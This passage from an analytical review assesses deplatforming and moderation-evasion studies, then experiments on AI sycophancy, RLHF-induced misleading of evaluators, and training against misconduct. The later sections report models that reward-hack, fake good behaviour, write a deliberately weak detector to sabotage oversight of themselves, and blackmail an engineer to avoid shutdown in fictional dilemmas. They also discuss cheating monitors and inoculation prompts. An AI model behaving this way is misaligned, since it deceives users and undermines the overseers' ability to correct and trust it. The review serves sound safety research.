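Both communities lost most of their members, but total posts hardly fell in one and rose in the other. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues nevertheless report that the moves cut daily posts by 55% and 73% of their earlier averages. They fitted one straight line to the activity before each move and another to the activity after it, then measured the gap between the lines on the day of the move. Posting by the Trump supporters fell sharply and then recovered, partly because of the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. The r/Incels forum had been growing quickly, and the method assumes that it would have kept growing. The ban reduced posting a great deal if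 that is right, but may have slightly increased it if the forum was about to level off.

The researchers also scored posts for toxicity with a program trained on human ratings. They matched 8,651 users of r/The_Donald to accounts with the same name on the new site. Among those with toxic posts in both periods, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32%. The smaller group of matched r/Incels users showed no significant change. The matched r/The_Donald users also posted less, typically by about 43%. Together these figures imply that a typical user made roughly a quarter fewer toxic posts, although they cover slightly different sets of people.

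The study had no comparison community, so the rise in toxicity may have had other causes. The increase remained when the researchers excluded the weeks after Floyd's death, but the move also came just before the coronavirus pandemic took hold in the United States. After the move, the least active matched users roughly doubled their posting, while the most active cut theirs to about a quarter of its earlier level. The researchers took this as evidence that the move had not inflamed a dedicated core, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern even without a ban.

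### Twitter, Parler and the accounts removed in 2021

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. McCabe and colleagues (2024) tracked a panel of more than 500,000 users and found that less misinformation circulated afterwards, both from the removed accounts and from people who had followed them. Many other users who had spread misinformation left voluntarily. Because the removals came within days of the attack, which also changed what people were discussing, the researchers could not determine how much of the decline the removals had caused. They also did not measure what the departed users did elsewhere.

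Some of the people whom Twitter banned moved to Gettr, a platform popular with the far right. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) compares banned users on Gettr with similar users who still had their Twitter accounts. The two groups looked alike except that the banned users were more active on Gettr and more likely to stay there. This is good evidence of displacement, but it covers only people who joined Gettr and so leaves out anyone who gave up social media after a ban.

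In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, another refuge for people who disliked Twitter's rules, and forced it offline. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study which found that this did not reduce Parler users' overall consumption of fringe platforms. Parler had no activity while it was offline, so the shutdown mainly moved these users' activity to other fringe platforms.

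Parler later returned with stricter rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that posts became less toxic and linked to fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience sites but contained more links to other questionable sources. Some users had moved to Gab, Rumble or Telegram by then, so even a real improvement among those who came back does not show that the whole group behaved better.

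Researchers can use search data to measure attention across all platforms at once. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected 165 bans of 101 influencers, such as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and compared interest in them with interest in influencers whom platforms banned later. Twelve months after a ban, Google searches for the influencer were 63% lower than expected from this comparison (95% interval 46% to 75%), and views of the influencer's Wikipedia page were 43% lower (24% to 57%). These bans made the news, so the results suggest that publicity alone is not enough to cause a lasting Streisand effect.

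The true effect may be smaller. Platforms tend to ban people at the height of a scandal, when attention would soon fall anyway, while influencers in the comparison group may not have reached that point yet. Temporary bans also reduced attention about as much as permanent ones. Audiences might not come back after even a short absence, or much of the decline might have had nothing to do with the bans. Google searches can also miss devoted fans who follow an influencer to Telegram, because they have no need to look him up.

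### Altered hashtags

People can also evade moderation without leaving the platform. Instagram stopped showing search results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had switched to misspelled versions of the tags, and that the misspellings grew more elaborate over time. Posts with the altered tags drew 15% to 30% more participation and support, and contained more references to self-harm.

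The restrictions worked as Instagram intended on the original tags. The altered tags show that users moved within the platform, and may have made the community harder for both moderators and worried relatives to find. It is unknown whether the restrictions increased the total amount of such material, since Instagram grew so much in those years that almost any topic would have gained posts. The people who learned a new spelling were also probably the most committed, which would make their posts look more extreme even if no one's behavior had changed.

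### Warning labels

Warning labels tell readers that a post is disputed without removing it. Sanderson and colleagues (2021) studied Donald Trump's tweets from around the 2020 election and found that those with labels spread further than those without. Tweets that Twitter blocked people from sharing also appeared more often on other platforms than his other tweets did.

Twitter labelled Trump's claims about a stolen election, which his supporters were especially keen to share, so the wider spread of the labelled tweets does not show that the labels drew attention to them. Suppose that, without labels, such a claim would get 60,000 retweets and one of his other tweets 30,000. If a label cuts retweets by a quarter, the labelled tweet still gets 45,000, 50% more than the unlabelled one. Sanderson and colleagues warned that their result did not show that labels had backfired.

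Studies with better comparisons suggest that labels help. In randomised experiments, Martel and Rand (2024) found that labels from fact-checkers reduced both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by about a quarter. The effect was smaller among people who distrusted fact-checkers, but even for them the labels did not backfire. The participants were answering a survey, so their sharing was hypothetical.

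Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied community notes, the corrections that users write on posts on X (formerly Twitter). They compared posts that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts that had none at the time. Reposts fell by almost half after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over the whole life of a post, because most of the sharing had happened before the note. The main weakness of these notes seems to be that they arrive late, not that they attract attention to the post.

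### When suppression draws attention

A ban can bring a new audience only to something that many people have not yet heard of. Almost nobody knew about Streisand's photograph. Among the 25 most-banned books, loans rose by about 25% for authors who had written relatively few books but did not rise for more established authors. Most of the banned influencers were already well known, so they had less to gain from publicity and more to lose when a platform stopped recommending them.

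People who already depend on the material may evade a block. When China blocked Instagram, its most popular users there, measured by likes and comments, were the most likely to get around the block. They had no good substitute, VPNs were cheap, and the government did not punish people for using them. A block should cause less evasion where any of these conditions is missing.

Visibility helps a ban backfire but isn't enough on its own. Loans rose by about 25% for banned books that got a lot of attention on Twitter and hardly at all for the rest, although books that are becoming popular also generate more tweets. The Saudi arrests were also highly visible but produced only a brief spike in searches. Roberts told Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, that obvious censorship signals that a government has something to hide, whereas small delays can steer impatient users elsewhere without their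 noticing. Reddit sometimes combines obvious restrictions with added inconvenience by quarantining a subreddit, which hides it from search and puts a warning page in front of it. Quarantine reduced the flow of newcomers to the communities studied, but any drop in toxicity among the remaining members was short-lived.

The effect of imposing a restriction suddenly depends on who has to adapt. China slowed Google down for about four years before blocking it completely in 2014, which may have given users time to move gradually to domestic services. The sudden loss of Instagram interrupted conversations that people wanted to finish. However, a gradual restriction also gives an organised community time to prepare. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald eight months before it restricted posting, and the moderators used the time to build a new site and advertise it. That site had about 48% as many people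 posting as the old forum. The r/Incels forum had only two weeks between quarantine and ban, and its replacement had about 13% as many people posting as the original. The two communities differed in many other ways, and some r/Incels members moved to another subreddit, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Exposure to uncensored news can also increase demand for it. Chen and Yang gave some of the students with free access small incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. After the incentives ended, these students spent on average 435% more time on such sites, and about 23% of the newly exposed students eventually paid to keep their access. They had apparently underestimated how much they would value the news. Censorship can therefore keep demand low by preventing people from finding out what they are missing, and a sudden block that leads them to bypass the firewall could undo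 this effect.

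## Experiments on preference training and sycophancy

Preference training uses people's reactions to a model's answers to change how the model behaves. In theory, this makes the model more sycophantic whenever answers that agree with users carry more weight in training than answers that correct them. Experiments show that agreeing answers sometimes do carry more weight, but also that sycophancy has other causes.

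### How researchers measure sycophancy

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models multiple-choice questions from invented users who first described themselves and their views on subjects such as politics and philosophy. They counted a model as sycophantic if it chose the answer the user would favor. Larger models did this more often, which was worrying because most abilities improve with size. But many of these questions have no agreed answer, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

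In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and two versions of Claude on tasks closer to ordinary use. The assistants commented more favorably on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution if the user said they liked it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet if asked. In the last test, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

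Changing an answer after a challenge can be reasonable, because a user's doubt is some evidence that the answer is wrong. But if an assistant apologizes for nearly every correct answer, the user can't tell from its apologies which answers were wrong.

### What preference training adds

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so these tests can't show whether the feedback caused their sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then measured how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. Raters were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

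They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive wrong answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. This overstates the problem because the correction gave no reasons and the wrong answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the wrong answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the wrong answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These raters did not necessarily hold the misconception and could not look anything up, so many of their errors probably came from persuasion rather than flattery.

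Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes both increased. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced repetition of mistakes and acceptance of wrong suggestions. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began. A model trained to predict human writing has presumably learned that people often agree with each other, so unbiased raters would not have prevented all of the sycophancy.

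*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias in three sets of human comparisons and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. In two of the sets, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time when the two answers differed in agreeableness. In the third, Community Alignment, which sampled raters across five countries, they did so about 52% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. If the same gap applied to false beliefs, training at β = 1 would raise agreement with them from 40% to 49%.

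Raters' preference for agreeable answers varies across datasets. In Chatbot Arena, when the prompt made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The difference was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's raters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, so this fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that such ratings are the most biased. However, the datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody trained models on each one separately to compare the results.

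### More convincing wrong answers

A model can also earn approval by making its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks and asked people to check the models' work before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

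For reading, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
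| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate after training. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

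This is displacement, since the errors persisted but evaluators caught fewer of them. It is not sycophancy in the narrow sense, because the evaluators had not told the model what they believed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, which suggests the faulty reward was responsible.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a model rewarded for passing simple tests should get better at passing them. The reading result with the general reward model is better evidence, because that reward came from ordinary votes. But even before training, the evaluators did little better than chance at the reading task. People with more time or better tools for checking might be harder to mislead.

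### Warmth without raters

Training can make a model more sycophantic even if nobody rates its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses.

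The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average across questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness without stating a belief. The 11-point increase reflects more than sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when users expressed no belief. The false belief added about 3.6 points.

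To check whether any further training would make the models less accurate, the researchers also trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone was not the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

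The warm rewrites may explain part of the effect. Ibrahim and colleagues checked a sample of 50 against the originals, but warmer wording could easily soften a correction without making it false, and the models could have learned to soften their own corrections. Instructing models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. Since the aim was warmth, the loss of accuracy is a side effect rather than a backfire, but it shows that training for raters' approval is not the only way to make models sycophantic.

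### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers on questions about personal life. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. Given posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author in 51% of cases.

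The second figure is weak evidence of sycophancy. The models had to give a one-word verdict, and every post came from someone readers had judged wrong, so a model that answered at random would have sided with the author half the time. A matching set of posts by people judged right would show whether the models favored the author or were just inaccurate. The comparison with human advice is more informative, although it counts only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, a median of 885 per model out of 3,027 questions.

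In three experiments with 2,405 people, the researchers then measured how such advice affects users. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a response that either took their side or found them at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got the sycophantic advice rated themselves as more in the right, by 43% to 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 21% to 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live conversations. Neither a more neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed these effects.

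The preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that people in the live conversations rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. If a company trains on such ratings, its model will side with users more often. Users who like this may return and give more of the same feedback. Even a company that ignores ratings has a commercial reason to keep a model that people come back to. Cheng and colleagues showed that this incentive exists, but they did not train a model on the ratings to measure how much sycophancy it produces.

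The live experiment also lacked a neutral adviser. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of flattery and criticism, and some of the criticism was presumably undeserved. People rated the flattering version only 9% higher than the critical one. A fair adviser might have been about as popular as the flattering one, which would give companies less reason to flatter users.

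### Repairs and the opposite error

The critical chatbot in that experiment is also the clearest example of overshoot here. It was an experimental tool, not an attempt to fix sycophancy, but it shows how easily telling a model not to side with the user can make it side against everyone.

Most tests of actual repairs focus on whether sycophancy falls, but a repair can reduce sycophancy and still make a model less accurate. Suppose 80% of the claims that users make are true, and a model endorses 95% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. It is wrong about 12% of all claims. A repair that lowers these rates to 70% and 10% cuts sycophancy by three-quarters but makes the model wrong about 26% of claims, because it now rejects 30% of the true ones.

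Training on synthetic data carries this risk. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) found that models did drastically worse at simple arithmetic when the user asserted that 1 + 1 = 956446, as *Helpful, harmless, honest?* recounts. To fix this, they trained models on artificial examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion of it. This teaches a model to ignore the user's opinion, which is correct for those examples but wrong when the user is a doctor describing a patient. A test in which every user is mistaken can't detect this damage. Penalizing agreement carries the same risk unless developers know which users are wrong.

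Asking for honesty in a prompt can reduce sycophancy without retraining, but only if the reward model can recognize which answer is true. Sharma and colleagues had Claude 2's reward model score conversations that each began with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's agreement to give them. The answers it selected were consistently less sycophantic than those it selected without the request, but still much more sycophantic than those chosen by an ideal judge who always prefers the truth.

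Rule-based feedback replaces human raters with an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write criteria for 20 admirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", although the request for criteria had not mentioned agreement. For each quality, they trained a small Llama model on the criteria and on a second set that favored the opposite quality.

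After training with the original criteria, the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% with the opposite criteria and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The well-meant criteria made sycophancy slightly worse, and reversing them helped little, since the rate was only one percentage point lower than with the neutral judge. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effects went in both directions.

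### Would prohibitions work better?

Quan Cheng argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that developers should teach models mainly what people reject. Which of two answers is better depends on who is asking and why, so no set of comparisons can fully capture it, and a model learns a crude substitute, such as agreeing with the user. By contrast, an error like "Paris is the capital of Germany" is wrong in any context, and people can check it without knowing the ideal answer. Each prohibition rules out more bad answers without readmitting any, so with enough prohibitions, almost any remaining answer should be acceptable.

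The paper has no new experiments, but it cites research in which models that learned only from their wrong answers did as well on mathematics problems as models trained by standard methods. Negative feedback succeeded there, but mathematics is an unusually favorable case because a program can check the answers. A human rater who shares a user's misconception will mark a correction as an error, and the negative feedback will then train the model not to make that correction.

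In the idealized training formula, adding a constant to every score has no effect on the trained model, so scoring good answers 0 and bad ones −1 is equivalent to scoring them 1 and 0. The result depends on whether the judge identifies the bad answers correctly. Real training methods can respond differently to positive and negative examples, but none of them can correct the judge's labeling mistakes.

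Prohibitions can also encourage sycophancy directly, as the rule against challenging the user's position did. A model can obey a long list of prohibitions by saying very little, which would be overshoot. Quan Cheng concedes that helpfulness and tone may need positive feedback, and proposes using prohibitions mainly for safety, accuracy and consistency.

The paper's evidence about sycophancy is weaker still. The paper claims that Claude was less sycophantic than its rivals because Anthropic trained it against written principles, and cites Sharma and colleagues for the comparison. But in that comparison, Claude 1.3 wrongly apologized on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 was the most resistant to wrong suggestions. Claude 2's reward model relied on human judgments of helpfulness and used AI judgments only for harmlessness.

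### Recent models

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published results for 14 more recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, averaging about 22%, and some Claude models were close to zero. That fits Quan Cheng's claim better than the 2023 results do, but developers change so much between versions that it can't show which training method produced the low rates.

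Adding a short profile of the user just before their message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The models also agreed more often with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34%) than with the most receptive users (14%).

The test can't show whether the best models achieved their low rates by overshooting, because a model that challenged every claim would get a perfect score. The claims in the test's messages were false, disputed or impossible to verify, and its main measure does not penalize a model for contradicting a user who is right.

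## Experiments on training models against misconduct

Researchers have also trained models against misconduct more serious than flattery, such as cheating on a task or sabotaging a user's work. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and the research group Redwood Research, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As thezvi recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they took a model trained only to predict text, gave it hints about reward hacking, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training.

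The model learned to hack, as expected, but at the same point in training it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake good behavior. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's code, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misconduct. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

### Safety training that worked only in chat

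MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary preference training, using prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job over many steps, and it continued to sabotage the research. This is displacement rather than a backfire, because nothing suggests that the training made the model's behavior in agent tasks worse. However, a developer who tested the model only in chat would have thought the problem was solved.

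More varied safety training worked better, as did closing the loopholes so that hacking no longer earned a reward. When hacking failed half the time, the harm was roughly half as large. Deleting examples of hacking from the training data did not help.

One remedy was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but its other misconduct fell almost to the level of a model that had never hacked. The proposed explanation is that rewarding a forbidden act teaches the model to be the kind of assistant that does forbidden things, while rewarding a permitted act does not. If that is right, telling a model not to hack could backfire when training still rewards hacking, because each rewarded hack would also be an act of disobedience.

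Oliver Habryka, in a reply that thezvi quotes, objected that permission doesn't help when a model hacks on a task that really matters. The objection is correct if the target behavior is hacking, which the permission did not reduce, but it is weaker if the target is the sabotage and deceit that came with the hacking.

### Training on the test and teaching reasons

In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. When they added tool descriptions to the same chat exercises and varied the instructions, misconduct in the dilemmas fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the users' requests.

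They also tried the obvious correction, which was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas much like those in the test, with answers in which the assistant behaved well. The test covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training data below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
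| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little. Adding the assistant's ethical reasoning to its answers helped much more. In the data for the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test.

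In a separate automated audit of other kinds of misconduct, training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no reduction, while the model trained on advice did best. Training on test-like dilemmas had therefore reduced misconduct mainly in the test itself. It also made the test less useful, because a low score was now weaker evidence about behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very unlike the test.

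Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles works better than demonstrating good behavior alone. The test scores support this, but the audit doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The largest set of test-like dilemmas also contained reasons, and its benefits did not carry over. The advice data contained reasons too, but its subject differed from the test's, which may explain why its benefits carried over. The quality of the advice also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's published principles for its behavior, misconduct on the test was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

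In another experiment, training on both documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs that behave well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although this data also looked nothing like the test.

### Asking for the misconduct during training

Telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable is a form of inoculation prompting. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025, in papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025; Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025). The developer starts with training examples that teach something useful along with something unwanted. The developer adds an instruction to each prompt asking for the unwanted behavior, leaves the answers unchanged, and trains the model to imitate them. When people start using the model, the developer removes the instruction.

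Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on these answers normally learns to do both. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

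Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behavior less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it. In the simplest case, where the model only chooses between two languages, each Spanish example pushes it towards Spanish in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives to Spanish. The push is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, about twenty times smaller. The capitals are as surprising as before, so the model should still learn them in full. In practice, one of the two models tested learned the capitals less well, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

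The researchers tested the idea by first teaching a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish and someone called Alice writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly, although it had no connection to Spanish before this training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

The method also worked on less artificial faults. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, reward hacks and odd tastes in art, all of which caused some emergent misalignment. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced it in all three cases. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model only on programs that cheated by passing one visible test and failing others. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before the training.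 They also reduced abuse in replies to forum posts, and sycophancy about arithmetic in a model whose training examples had always praised the user for being right.

Some of these gains might come from using one prompt in training and another in testing. Wichers and colleagues tested this with irrelevant instructions, such as not to use a certain programming language, and these worked much worse. Instructions that produced more misconduct before training usually worked better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, no instruction produced any cheating before training, so the researchers could not use this measure to choose one.

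The effect depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise, but most left the model at least as likely to endorse wrong answers as training without inoculation did. Where endorsement rose, the intervention backfired on sycophancy because the instruction described the wrong part of the problem.

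Inoculation may work less well on models that have already had safety training. The instructions used to inoculate a model tend to work best when they bring out the unwanted behavior, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that they often failed to bring it out at all, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

### Misconduct that returns

The twenty-fold difference in the example also suggests the main weakness of inoculation, which is that a model that misbehaves only when asked is still able to misbehave. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to follow instructions to misbehave. Tan and colleagues found that even an instruction to write secure code could bring back the broader misconduct in models they had inoculated while training them on insecure code.

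Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that the problem isn't confined to inoculation. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers in a format like that of the code, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code in the training data and 25% with 90%. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

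A model that had learned from insecure code still misbehaved in the code-like format after later safety training on 10,000 harmless conversations. After inoculation, the original instruction brought the misconduct back, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller when the model had learned from its own answers or from answers that included reasoning, which is closer to how companies use inoculation.

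Dubiński and colleagues point out that the remedies also reduced misconduct when the cues were present, compared with leaving the model untreated, so the remedies did not backfire. The danger is that a developer sees a score near zero on the usual test and does no further testing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a related method, which marks bad examples with an invented word at an earlier stage of training. The misalignment rate was 0.21 under the usual test prompt and as high as 0.51 when the prompt contained a cue related to the invented word.

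An instruction that users can't write might prevent ordinary English from bringing the behavior back. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) taught three models a new token that stood for the unwanted behavior, used it as the whole instruction during training, and removed it before testing. When a user typed the English instruction, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned on several sets of harmful examples after an earlier version of inoculation, compared with at most 8% after the new method. The paper's analysis suggests that the behavior remains in the model but is harder to elicit. With full access to the model's internals, an automated search could recover much of it in two of the three models.

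The new method failed on sycophancy and harassment, and some of OLMo's scores suggest that inoculation backfired on that model. After training on abusive forum replies, OLMo's harassment score was 0.09 without inoculation and about 0.20 with each of three versions of it. OLMo also endorsed wrong arithmetic more often with the new token (18%, up from 15%), though not with the older versions. The other two models' harassment scores fell slightly, and each figure is an average over only three training runs. The experiment is worth repeating, especially because OLMo's harassment score rose under all three versions.

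Most of these experiments trained models to imitate fixed answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an instruction that invites hacking may also produce more hacks for the training to reward. Africa and Holmes report that inoculation only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model kept hacking while its other misconduct fell. Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

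### When penalties work

Developers can also penalize the misconduct directly. In the avoidance model described earlier, a penalty that is too small leaves cheating more profitable than honesty. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, varied the size of the penalty while training the small model Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. Its instructions permitted shortcuts, such as writing the expected outputs into the program instead of solving the problem. The reward for each attempt was

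R − λψ

where R is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is a monitor's score for cheating, from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. A shortcut that the monitor is sure about earns 1 − λ, and an honest failure earns 0. At λ = 0.5, cheating and getting caught therefore still pays better than failing honestly. The two are equal at λ = 1, and honest failure pays better above that.

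Jiang and colleagues compared their own monitor with one that reads the model's internal activity after asking whether it had answered truthfully. A separate AI judge then labeled the programs that passed the tests on new problems:

| Penalty weight λ | Cheating among passes, their monitor | Cheating among passes, the other monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 82–91% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 53% |
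| 1 | 30% | 39% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 16% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 2–4% |

For the two weakest penalties, the training included problems the model could pass only by taking a shortcut. This mixture does not explain the difference, because the strongest penalty also worked on it. After more training, cheating at λ = 1 fell to zero with their monitor but was still 51% with the other monitor. At λ = 0.5, cheating remained high with their monitor.

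Strong penalties raised honest passes from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%, so they did not cause the overshoot that a developer might fear, in which the model gives up on honest work. In the mixed training, however, the total pass rate fell from about 45% without a penalty to about 28% with the strongest one, by a rough calculation from the published shares. A developer who watched only the total pass rate would have thought that the penalty had made the model worse, although the model solved more than three times as many problems honestly.

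The weakest penalty looks worse by the same calculation. Cheating passes were about 36% of attempts without a penalty and 41% with λ = 0.5 and the researchers' own monitor. The share of passes that involved cheating barely changed, but the model passed more often. The penalty clearly failed to reduce cheating, but a difference of this size, calculated from rounded averages, isn't enough to establish that it backfired.

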